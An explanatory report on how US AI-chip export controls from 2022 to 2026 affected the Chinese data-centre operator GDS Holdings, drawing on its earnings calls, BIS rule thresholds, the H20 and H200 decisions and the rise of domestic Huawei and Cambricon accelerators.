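# GDS Holdings and the effect of US chip export controls on Chinese data centres

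## GDS's business and the first chip controls, 2022 to 2024

GDS Holdings is a Chinese company that builds and runs data centres, where cloud and internet companies keep their servers. It is based in Shanghai, listed on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong, and one of the largest operators in China independent of the telecoms carriers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best known of them. GDS's customers, rather than GDS itself, buy the chips used in its data centres, and how much space they want depends partly on how many chips they can get.

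The controls' effect is hard to measure because GDS's orders from Chinese cloud companies had already dwindled by the autumn of 2022, for reasons that had little to do with chips. Its management hardly mentioned chip supply for a year afterwards.

### What GDS sells, and to whom

GDS customers lease floor space with electricity, cooling, backup equipment and network connections, and install their own servers there. GDS calls itself neutral between carriers and clouds in its *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), meaning that tenants can connect to any of the major telecoms networks and to the large public clouds, many of which keep equipment in the same buildings.

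A few very large tenants dominate GDS's business. According to GDS Holdings (2022), nearly all of its backlog that November (capacity that customers have booked but GDS does not yet bill) belonged to about ten cloud and internet companies, nine of them Chinese. GDS usually describes customers by type rather than by name, but its founder and chairman, William Huang, said in GDS Holdings' *GDS Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that the largest customer had announced plans to split off its cloud business, which fits Alibaba.

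Chip rules therefore affect GDS through the purchasing decisions of perhaps a dozen customers. A customer that cannot get the accelerators it wants may postpone its next order or, if it has already signed a contract, move in late. It may instead fill the space with weaker accelerators, Chinese-made ones or ordinary servers, in which case GDS loses nothing. Or it may lease space outside China, where the chips are easier to obtain. GDS could gain from this, because from 2022 it was building data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

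The controls can also expose data centre operators to legal liability. In *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns operators that only host their tenants' servers not to assume that the rules don't apply to them. US controls follow the hardware for as long as it exists, and a non-US operator can face liability if restricted chips are found in its data centres. This compliance risk is separate from a loss of demand.

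### From booking to full billing

A contract starts with a booking. GDS Holdings (2026) explained on its August 2026 call with analysts that the sales agreement contains a take-or-pay commitment, which makes the customer pay for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. The agreement also fixes a delivery date, up to four quarters after the booking, and GDS builds or finishes the space in the meantime. During the move-in that follows, the customer installs its servers in stages and its bill rises with them. For its forecasts, GDS assumes that the move-in takes four quarters on average and proceeds at a steady pace. Full billing can therefore begin as much as two years after signature. The agreement often includes a reservation as well, which is further capacity at the site that GDS holds for the customer but the customer has not yet committed to take.

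Terms were looser in the first years of the controls, when the standard contract gave customers two years to move in. Dan Newman, the chief financial officer, told analysts in May 2023 that internet companies tended to need about one year, while cloud companies used the full two and had recently taken longer. GDS can charge the full price for empty space once the period ends, but Newman called this "a commercial decision", so the company could be lenient with a customer that accounts for a large share of its business.

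Leaving a contract altogether costs a customer money. In the second quarter of 2023 one customer gave up 3,000 square metres of its backlog, and GDS booked RMB70.7 million of revenue from the termination (GDS Holdings, 2023). That is roughly eleven months' rent at the company's average rate of about RMB2,100 per square metre per month. A charge of that size deters customers from leaving, but it is not prohibitive for a company that has no use for the space.

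GDS reports several measures of capacity, all in square metres of floor. Area in service is finished space that is ready for customers. The commitment rate is the share of it that customers have contracted for, and the utilisation rate is the share that they actually occupy. On 30 June 2026, according to GDS Holdings, the area in service was 684,977 square metres and customers utilised 542,236 of them:

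542,236 ÷ 684,977 = 79.2%

The commitment rate on that day was 92.4%, or about 632,900 square metres. Customers had not yet occupied a little over 90,000 square metres of that space. About 52,000 square metres more were uncommitted. GDS also had 170,355 square metres under construction, and customers had already committed to 89.2% of it, so the total backlog was 242,566 square metres.

These figures do not measure compute utilisation, the share of installed chips' capacity that is doing work, and GDS does not report it. A hall full of idle accelerators counts as fully utilised.

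A chip shortage would reduce new bookings first, because customers are free not to sign. Customers who had already signed could not easily back out, but they could take all the time their contracts allowed to fill their space. The gap between the commitment rate and the utilisation rate would therefore widen next, as GDS kept delivering space on schedule. Revenue would be affected last. The utilisation rate is a poor indicator on its own, because GDS can raise it by building less. It rose from 67% to 72% between early 2022 and early 2023, in a weak market, and Huang credited the slower pace of construction.

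### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule created a control category, 3A090. Anyone shipping a chip in that category to China needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

A chip fell into the category only if it met both of two conditions. First, its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. BIS later named this product total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying by bit length puts operations of different lengths on one scale, so a chip that performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 4,992 either way. Second, its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to reach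 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to one another, so slow links waste part of their computing power.

Nvidia's A100, the standard accelerator of the time, had a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. It met both thresholds so narrowly that BIS seems to have set them to catch this chip. Its successor, the H100, far exceeded both, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a link of 900 gigabytes per second.

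Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It made versions for China, the A800 and the H800, with the link between chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the peak AI computing speed unchanged. Chinese cloud companies could buy these legally for about a year. The slower link slowed the training of large models across many chips but had little or no effect on work that needed only one or a few.

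The second rule, of 17 October 2023, closed this route. BIS dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from more small, efficient chips. Exporters also had to notify BIS before shipping a band of chips below these limits.

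| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 900 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 826 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 814 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |

The A800 and H800 failed two tests in the new rule, one on TPP alone and one on density. In response, Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 to stay within the new limits.

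The 2023 rule also required a licence to ship these chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Such a company could no longer install newly bought H100s in a hall it leased in Malaysia, but it could still rent computing time there on chips that a non-Chinese company owned.

The two rules mattered very differently for GDS's accounts. The first ended sales of the best chips but left close substitutes available until the second removed those too.

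### A slump that was already under way

On 30 September 2022, a week before the first US chip export controls, customers had contracted for 95.6% of GDS's area in service but were using only 70.5% of it, according to GDS Holdings (2022). The controls cannot have caused this gap, which amounted to about a quarter of the area in service.

On the November 2022 call, six weeks after the rule, neither management nor any analyst mentioned chips or export controls. GDS said demand in China had slowed and that it was "holding tight" until a recovery. Huang told analysts that one group of customers had cut capital spending for the whole year. (The transcript has "churn player", almost certainly a mishearing of "cloud player", since he then contrasts this group with the internet companies, which were busy.) He said a recovery would take time because China's Covid policy had not changed much. A couple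 of customers had asked to extend their move-in from two years to three, and GDS agreed. It postponed nearly 59,000 square metres of completions to 2023 and later. GDS expected to spend about RMB6 billion on construction in mainland China in 2022, a few billion less than in previous years, and RMB3.5 billion in 2023.

On a call in March 2023, Jonathan Atkin, an analyst at RBC, asked whether supply-chain constraints were affecting customers' ability to get servers and so to move in (GDS Holdings, 2023). Huang did not mention chips in his answer, but talked about his customers' mood, the rebound in consumer spending and the resale value of space in Beijing. Elsewhere on the call he blamed the slow move-in of 2022 on lockdowns and "other macro factors". He was encouraged by official statements in support of internet platforms, which had been through a long regulatory campaign.

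On the same call, Huang said cloud companies had once supplied 85 to 90% of new demand but supplied almost none in 2022. On other occasions, GDS put their share of 2022 bookings at about 20%. By either figure, cloud demand had fallen sharply, and most of 2022 was over before the first chip rule existed.

The most convincing explanation of why they withdrew comes from the May 2023 call. GDS had grown from 20 data centres to more than 100 in five years, which it believed was the largest development programme of any data-centre company in the world. It built data centres on the basis of customers' commitments, and the cloud companies usually committed early, using resource plans that looked three or more years ahead. When their growth slowed, they had halls they did not immediately need. Huang said demand was soft "mainly" because large customers needed more time to absorb this inventory. In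 November he added that the cloud companies had changed strategy and now wanted better revenue rather than more of it, after years in which their sales figures had included a good deal of network and system-integration work.

GDS responded by focusing on finishing what it had already sold. It planned to take new orders selectively, start few new projects and only for customers with a confirmed move-in date, and keep annual spending in China between RMB2 billion and RMB3 billion.

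### Chips enter the account

AI came up in these calls from March 2023, when an analyst asked about ChatGPT, but only as something that would matter later. In May Huang expected it to affect bookings in China in one or two years. In August he said 12 to 18 months. GDS Holdings said the delay was because Chinese models were "a little bit behind the US", and no one mentioned chip supply.

On 22 November 2023, five days after the second rule took effect, management named chip supply as a constraint on demand for the first time in five successive quarterly calls. GDS Holdings (2023) said customers needed more time to develop their models, adapt to new regulations and "solve the chip supply issue". Asked what was holding back demand, Huang put the cloud companies' change of strategy first and the lag behind American models second, then added chips, a problem he thought would take 12 months, maybe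 18, to resolve.

The timing makes it likely that the second rule affected GDS's customers in a way that the first did not, as the thresholds would also suggest. But it is hard to tell from GDS's actions how large the effect was. Both before and after the rule, GDS forecast that AI demand would arrive in 12 to 18 months, so on Huang's round numbers the expected date had slipped by only a quarter. On the call where it repeated that forecast, GDS also said it would spend about RMB2.5 billion in China in 2024, RMB1 billion less than in 2023. It had already set a range of RMB2 billion to RMB3 billion six months earlier, so the reduction does not appear to be a reaction to the rule.

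Bookings followed a similar pattern. GDS Holdings won about 50,000 square metres of new orders in China in 2023, flat on the year before, according to a machine-made summary of its March 2024 call. The summary also reports that management described AI demand as real but limited by the supply of accelerators, and expected a stronger recovery in late 2024 or 2025. Even with bookings flat at a low level, the controls may have had an effect, because without them AI orders might have lifted 2023 above 2022, as they were doing in other countries. But bookings would also have been flat if Chinese developers were simply running later, as GDS said in the summer of 2023.

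Silence on an earnings call is also weak evidence. GDS may not have known why a customer was hesitating, and as a Chinese company with an American listing it had reasons to say little about US policy or its customers' chip purchases. Still, it discussed lockdowns, regulators and its customers' surplus space, and once chips became a problem it said so within days.

Location also helps explain why GDS had little AI business. In May 2024 GDS Holdings (2024) reported that there had not been much AI-driven demand in tier 1 markets, in and around the largest cities, where nearly all of its sites were. AI projects were going ahead in remote parts of China, mainly to develop models, which does not need to happen near users, but GDS did not compete for them. Some of the AI business that GDS lacked had therefore gone to other operators, and customers had found accelerators of some kind for those remote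 sites.

Meanwhile, customers in China were moving into space they had ordered earlier. They moved into 17,000 square metres in the first quarter of 2024, the most since 2020, while new bookings there came to only about 9,000. GDS planned to complete around 60,000 square metres in China that year, twice the annual figure for 2022 and 2023, but kept its budget at RMB2.5 billion because it had already paid for much of the work. It expected to spend the same or less in each of the next year or two. GDS was also making its buildings suitable for AI. New sites had an average power supply of 10 to 15 kilowatts per rack of servers, up from 8 a few years earlier, and GDS told analysts in November 2023 that it could serve racks using 40 kilowatts.

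### The business in Johor

GDS shifted spending from mainland China to projects abroad. Its 2023 budget assigned RMB4 billion to international projects and RMB3.5 billion to the mainland, and sites outside the mainland accounted for 45% of the space customers booked in the first half of that year. The first tenant in Johor was a Chinese internet company. Part of its capacity had liquid cooling, which Huang linked to servers with AI accelerators. Newman thought AI demand was materialising faster there than in China.

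The chip controls are unlikely to explain GDS's first order in Johor, because the customer awarded it the 64 megawatts in the third quarter of 2022, before BIS issued the first rule. GDS attributed the expansion to its Chinese customers' growth overseas and to demand spilling over from Singapore, which had stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Access to chips may have contributed to later orders, since a customer that wanted H100s in 2023 had an obvious reason to prefer Malaysia, but GDS did not give this as a reason on its calls that year.

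By autumn 2024, GDS's position in China had improved without a rush of AI orders. Customers were moving in faster, and utilisation reached 74.4% at the end of September, a figure that still included the international arm. In the third-quarter results of GDS Holdings (2024), Huang described the strategy in China as delivering the backlog "while being selective on new orders".

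## The H20 reversals and the pause in AI orders, 2025

The AI orders that GDS had been forecasting since 2023 arrived in the first quarter of 2025, most of them in a single contract. An existing customer, one of the largest cloud and internet companies, booked about 40,000 square metres with 152 megawatts of power at two campuses, in Langfang near Beijing and Changshu near Shanghai. GDS told analysts in March that this was its largest single order ever in China. Its bookings for all of 2024 had totalled 49,000 square metres.

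GDS had to deliver the space within six months, and the customer committed to fill it within the following six months. GDS could meet this schedule because it had already invested in both campuses. Completing them added RMB2.3 billion to a planned 2025 budget of RMB2.5 billion.

Huang linked the new demand to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models had become famous that January. These models had brought forward demand for inference, which means running trained models to answer users' requests. Unlike training, inference is best done near users and existing cloud servers, where GDS has its sites. Bamboo Works (2025) reported that VNET, a rival operator, also attributed strong demand in early 2025 to DeepSeek.

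Huang said the order had "no chip supply risk". He did not say which chips the customer would use, but the customer probably had them already or was sure of getting them. For deployments more than a few quarters away, he preferred to "wait and see" whether customers could get chips. GDS was already cautious about later deployments three weeks before the United States restricted the H20, the most powerful AI accelerator that Nvidia could still sell freely in China.

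### The H20 and the April licence requirement

The H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the October 2023 limits, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was less than half the licence threshold of 4,800. Its performance density, about 2.9, was also well within the limit. For a chip of that density, exporters had to notify BIS if the TPP was 2,400 or more, and the H20 fell just below that level. Richard Windsor, an analyst cited by Mobile World Live, estimated that the H20 had 14% of the computing throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip.

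The rule put no limit on memory speed, and BIS had dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips. The H20 could therefore have the same 900-gigabyte-per-second link as the H100. Its memory was faster than the H100's, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

Fast memory speeds up inference because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H20 needs at least 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters but less than half a millisecond for the arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter. An H100 does the arithmetic much faster but needs about 21 milliseconds to read the parameters, so the H20 is faster for a single user.

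Real services answer many users at once and read the parameters once for the whole group, so arithmetic speed matters more. In this simplified example, it becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100's at nearly 300. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic speed, where the H20 is far behind the H100.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) said in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Reuters, 15 April) that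 AMD's MI308 was also restricted.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed (Nvidia, 2025).

On its May call, GDS (2025) still expected AI demand to take off, but only once the supply of chips became clearer. Huang argued that inference would be less affected than training because it runs on a mixture of accelerators and ordinary processors. He said customers had been testing domestic chips for a while, and he thought those chips would catch up within 12 months if imports became a problem.

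### Licences without shipments

In July the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales again, which Fortune (2025) described as part of a trade truce with China. Officials began reviewing licence applications late that month. Nvidia told analysts on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that by 27 August some Chinese customers had licences but it had not shipped any H20s under them.

The government also wanted 15% of the revenue from licensed sales. It had not yet published a regulation requiring this, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the same call, and Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter.

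Meanwhile, the Chinese government was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Bloomberg reported on 12 August that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government-related work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

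A Chinese cloud company planning a data centre that August had little reason to count on the H20, because the US government could withdraw a licence as abruptly as it had granted it, and the Chinese government might object to the purchase.

### A quiet second quarter

GDS (2025) reported on its 20 August call that second-quarter bookings were 23,000 square metres, mainly from traditional internet and cloud business. Huang described AI demand as "relatively quiet due to the uncertainty of chip supply in China". He said customers could choose between imported and domestic chips, and had to weigh performance, technology and availability. He thought they would need some time to decide, and expected a clearer view "after a few more months".

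Some AI orders continued. When Sara Wang, an analyst at UBS, asked whether the new orders were for ordinary processors or accelerators, Huang said they were for both.

Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that chip supply looked more promising than it had in the spring. Newman replied that the problem would not be resolved quickly. He said customers seemed to be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips as well as the H20. The July reversal may therefore have given them another reason to delay, since a company that expects a better chip soon is less likely to commit to a hall designed around the current one.

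Newman was confident that bookings would have been much stronger without the supply problem, but his evidence, the first quarter, consists largely of one order. GDS's bookings vary widely from quarter to quarter, so a quieter quarter after a record contract would not have been surprising anyway. GDS was also choosing its orders carefully, partly because of its own doubts about chip supply. Still, customers kept booking space for ordinary cloud and internet services while large AI orders largely stopped, which is what a shortage of accelerators would produce.

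The pause did not reach move-ins:

| Quarter of 2025 | New bookings (m²) | Move-ins before departures (m²) | Status of the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 46,000 | about 20,000 | No licence needed |
| Second | about 23,000 | about 20,000 | Licence needed from 9 April |
| Third | 11,104 | 23,291 | Some licences granted, no shipments under them by late August |

Customers were filling space they had ordered earlier. GDS had begun the year with a backlog of 110,000 square metres in finished buildings and expected to deliver more than half of it in 2025. Those deliveries alone would provide about 14,000 square metres of move-ins a quarter, and newer orders with short move-in periods added more. These customers had signed take-or-pay contracts, and many needed space for ordinary servers, which the chip controls did not affect.

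The 152-megawatt order then helped to sustain the pace. All the data centres for that order had entered service by the end of September, which temporarily lowered the utilisation rate, according to GDS's *Announcement of the Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). The customer had placed the order before April, so it was due to move in during the months when others were hesitating.

### Land that could wait

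GDS could wait because it held sites for about 900 megawatts of future capacity in and around the largest cities. It called these sites "powered land", meaning land with electricity available. New power allocations near those cities were hard to get, and analysts asked several times that year whether the government was restricting them further. Huang said in May that GDS already had energy quotas for most of the 900 megawatts and that he did not expect new policy to affect them.

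The company had also done preliminary work on several sites. In November Huang said construction normally took nine to twelve months from the start of piling, and that GDS had once built a data centre within eight. So GDS could leave a site empty until a customer had chosen its chips, then deliver sooner than a competitor that still had to find power. If it had built in advance, it would have borne the cost of any further delay in chip supply.

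Idle land still ties up money, and GDS needed large orders eventually, but its expectations hardly changed during the pause. In May Huang was confident of developing all 900 megawatts within four years, which Newman estimated would cost about RMB5 billion a year if spread evenly. In August Huang still saw a good chance of developing it all over the next few years and was unsure only about the timing.

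GDS used the pause to raise money. It raised US$676 million from convertible bonds and new shares in the second quarter, and in the summer it sold finished data centres to a property fund listed in Shanghai. It did not cut construction. In November its 2025 budget was still about RMB4.8 billion, before subtracting the proceeds of such sales.

### The change of tone in November

In early November, Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Chinese regulators had gone beyond discouraging purchases and ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI accelerators. According to Oninvest's *China has banned AI chips from overseas in state-supported data centers*, which relays the Reuters report, projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide case by case on those further along.

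GDS is a private company with mostly private customers, so the ban may not have applied directly to many of its tenants. But Reuters found that most Chinese AI data-centre projects had received state support. Companies outside the ban could also see which chips Beijing wanted them to buy.

GDS (2025) was much more confident on 19 November than it had been in August. It had booked about 75,000 square metres, or 240 megawatts, in nine months and expected nearly 300 megawatts for the year, about 65% of it related to AI. Huang said Chinese chip companies were improving in performance, efficiency and production capacity. He took "domestic chips catching up" as a sign that the real opportunity for data centres had come. Large customers were discussing gigawatts of new demand, and GDS would take "a more aggressive approach to new business". It also planned to buy land with cheap power for AI training,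 a market it had previously left to others.

Bookings showed little sign of a recovery yet, and those in the third quarter were the lowest of the year so far. If 65% of the 300 megawatts was AI-related, AI orders came to about 195 megawatts. The first-quarter order, which Huang had called "AI-driven", accounted for 152 of them, leaving roughly 43 megawatts for the rest of the year, including orders that GDS still expected to sign by December.

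The case for domestic chips therefore rested mainly on Huang's conversations with customers and on their spending plans. He gave no figures for the chips. When Frank Louthan of Raymond James asked about customers' prospects of getting accelerators, management answered as if he had asked about DayOne, its former international business.

Newman was more guarded. He warned that "relatively subdued" bookings since the second quarter would affect growth in 2026. Orders that customers did not sign in the summer of 2025 could not be billed the following year. But he expected bookings to rise in 2026 and growth to accelerate afterwards. In March he had thought adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation, might grow by a low-teens percentage in 2026.

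### DayOne and the demand that went abroad

While AI orders in China paused, business outside the country grew rapidly. DayOne was GDS's international arm until the end of 2024, when it sold new shares to outside investors and GDS's stake fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. In the second quarter of 2025, DayOne added 246 megawatts of commitments, more than GDS booked in China in the first nine months of the year. That brought DayOne's total to over 780 megawatts. Huang estimated from memory that about 70% came from Chinese customers, for their business overseas.

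GDS's account suggests that little of this was Chinese AI demand escaping the chip controls. Huang said in May that about 90% of the capacity served ordinary processors and only about 10% served accelerators. The main Chinese customers used it for e-commerce, video and social media. By his estimate, accelerators would account for about 78 of the 780 megawatts, roughly half the size of the single order in Langfang and Changshu.

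Later evidence supports him in part. *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 on DayOne's prospectus for a US listing, reports that one customer supplied nearly 70% of DayOne's revenue in 2025. The Information, an American news site, identified the customer as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By September 2026 ByteDance had committed to 838 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for video services and e-commerce transactions. Spending on TikTok's shopping service in Southeast Asia had more than quadrupled in 2022, so ByteDance had good reason to lease space there regardless of which chips it could buy in China.

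There is some reason for doubt, because GDS had an interest in playing down the use of accelerators abroad when US officials were worried about Chinese companies getting restricted chips through third countries. The split by nationality may also hide some Chinese AI work, because when a Chinese company rents accelerators from an American cloud provider, the provider appears as DayOne's customer. Oracle, an American company that rents out computing power, was DayOne's second-largest customer in the first half of 2026, with about 15% of revenue.

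On the available figures, the controls explain only a small part of DayOne's growth up to mid-2025, perhaps a tenth if they were the reason for all its accelerator capacity. DayOne would have built some of that capacity anyway, to serve users in the region or non-Chinese customers. Most of the AI orders that GDS was missing in China that summer had not moved to DayOne.

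## Domestic chips and record bookings, 2026

AI orders in China recovered in the first half of 2026. GDS booked 470 megawatts in those six months, compared with the nearly 300 it had expected for all of 2025. In August it raised its target for the year from at least 500 megawatts to 1 gigawatt. GDS (2026) had told analysts in May that the recovery was the start of several years of growth, supported by "increasing availability of domestic chips".

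Some better American chips had also become legal to sell in China, but customers still could not count on getting them.

### Two governments' rules on imported chips

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS wrote the decision into its rules in January 2026. It had normally refused licences for chips this powerful, but would now judge each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualified, at 15,824 and 4,800, but Nvidia's newer B200 exceeded both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000.

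For each product, a supplier could ship to China at most half the computing power it shipped to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, and because they entered the country for testing, the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

China had its own restrictions. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese officials had told customs agents not to admit Nvidia's H200 chips. Two weeks later, it reported that officials had approved purchases of several hundred thousand H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia said in late February that the United States had approved small amounts for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them yet and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

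The United States was also looking at Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, which was the subject of a licensing notice on 31 May 2026. The October 2023 rule had not stopped these companies from renting computing time on chips that others owned. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January by 369 votes to 22, would let BIS control the use of chips over a network. Blocking such rentals would push more Chinese AI work back into China, but GDS would gain only if its customers could get chips there.

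In May, Timothy Zhao of Goldman Sachs asked how much of GDS's 2026 move-in forecast depended on domestic chips and how much on imported ones. Huang said it assumed domestic chips only, and that imports might bring "some upside". The assumption was fairly safe, because much of the space was for ordinary servers, and customers had booked most of it in 2025 or earlier.

### How the domestic chips compare

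Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI accelerators. Cambricon, a Beijing chip specialist, is another important supplier, and Alibaba and Baidu design accelerators for their own clouds. A large cloud company may therefore rent a hall from GDS and fill it with chips of its own design.

The table compares Nvidia's chips with the 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, and two successors Huawei announced that September. Huawei scheduled the 950PR for early 2026 and the 950DT for the end of that year. The 910C's TPP is an estimate, and the figures for the 950 series come from Huawei's announcement.

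| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |

All three Huawei chips do arithmetic several times faster than the H20, but none has faster memory, which matters for inference. Reading a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters from memory takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds, the 910C about 22 and the 950PR about 44. Huawei intends the 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts, where a chip can handle many tokens at once and arithmetic is the bottleneck. The 950DT, which has faster memory than the 950PR, is for generating answers and for training.

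By 2026, a customer that had lost access to the H20 could replace it with a domestic chip that was much better at training and, depending on the model, somewhat worse at inference. The H200 is still faster than all the domestic chips in both arithmetic and memory.

Software also makes it harder to switch to domestic chips. Most AI programs run on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and developers have to adapt and retest them before they run well on Huawei's or Cambricon's chips. Zhang (2026) reports in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that developers are turning to compatibility layers, software that lets existing programs run on different chips. The largest companies can best afford this work, and they are GDS's main customers.

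### Limits on output

Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes advanced chips with older equipment, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that only about one in five of Cambricon's best chips were usable. Cambricon still planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025.

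The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States has restricted its export to China since December 2024, so Chinese designers need a domestic source. The obvious candidate is CXMT, China's leading memory maker, but its revenue is weak evidence about the supply of memory for accelerators. Zhang reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was RMB118.7 billion, about seven times that of a year earlier. This figure covers all of CXMT's memory, most of which goes into ordinary computers and phones, and the company attributed part of the rise to higher prices in a worldwide shortage.

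Spending by the buyers is a better guide to how much equipment they were getting. In the first half of 2026, capital spending on computing rose by 71% at China Mobile, 97% at China Telecom and more than 80% at China Unicom, according to 王 (2026), in *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元*. The three carriers were cutting their total capital spending at the time. Alibaba said in May that it would exceed its three-year plan to spend RMB380 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure. The equipment maker ZTE increased its revenue from computing products by more than 70% in the first nine months of the year. These figures include buildings and ordinary servers, so they do not measure how many domestic accelerators the buyers received. Still, with so few imports, computing investment could hardly have grown this fast unless domestic output had also risen considerably.

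### More power for the same computing

Domestic chips need more electricity and space for a given amount of computing, which can increase the demand for data centres. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 910Cs, shows the difference. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 much faster chips:

- The Huawei system performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second with 559 kilowatts, or roughly 540 trillion per kilowatt.
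- The Nvidia system performs about 180,000 trillion with 145 kilowatts, or roughly 1,240 trillion per kilowatt.

For the same arithmetic, Huawei's system therefore needs about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's and, because it occupies 16 racks rather than one, nearly ten times as much space.

This comparison is with a chip that Nvidia could not sell in China. The gap is smaller with the H20. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese chips used 30 to 50% more electricity than the H20 to produce the same number of tokens.

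Spreading the work over more racks helps GDS. The Huawei system averages about 35 kilowatts per rack, within the 40 kilowatts that GDS told analysts in 2023 it could serve. Nvidia's system needs far more cooling in one place. But domestic systems are becoming denser. ZTE's newest cabinets can hold 128 accelerators each (王), four times as many as each rack that contains chips in Huawei's system.

Inefficient chips increase demand for GDS's data centres only when customers can get enough of them to meet their computing needs. Those customers lease more megawatts for the same amount of computing, while customers with a limited supply of chips lease only enough space for the chips they can get. Limited supply seems to have been more common in 2025, and GDS's orders in 2026 suggest that chips had become easier to get.

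### A year of record bookings

GDS began 2026 with 73,994 square metres under construction, 28% less than a year before, and planned to spend about RMB9 billion that year (GDS, 2026). It had just raised US$685 million for expansion by selling some of its DayOne shares and issuing preferred shares.

GDS Holdings received orders for about 210 megawatts in the first quarter and 260 in the second. It told analysts in August that all three of its largest customers had placed significant orders and that some newer AI companies were starting to buy. Customers had reserved another 600 megawatts since January, and GDS expected reservations for the year to exceed 1 gigawatt. Huang said that customers had turned all their reservations into orders over the previous 12 to 18 months. That record is encouraging, but it is short and covers a period of rising demand.

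Move-ins were slower to respond:

| | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Backlog at the start of 2026 | 450 |
| Bookings, first half | 470 |
| Net move-in, first half | 145 |
| Backlog at mid-year | 757 |
| Net move-in forecast, second half | 90 |
| Net move-in forecast, 2026 | 235 |
| Net move-in forecast, 2027 | more than double 2026 |

Newman explained that move-ins in 2026 reflected orders from 2025, which were very strong in the first quarter and weaker in the next three. The fall to 90 megawatts in the second half of 2026 is therefore partly a delayed effect of the pause over chip supply. The record orders of 2026 should start to lead to large numbers of move-ins only in the second half of 2027.

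The role of domestic chips in these orders depends on what customers will install. In August, Zhao asked how GDS's new business was split between accelerators (GPUs) and ordinary processors (CPUs). Huang had no detailed figures but guessed "maybe around 50-50", and said the GPU share might be a little higher in 2027 as domestic supply caught up.

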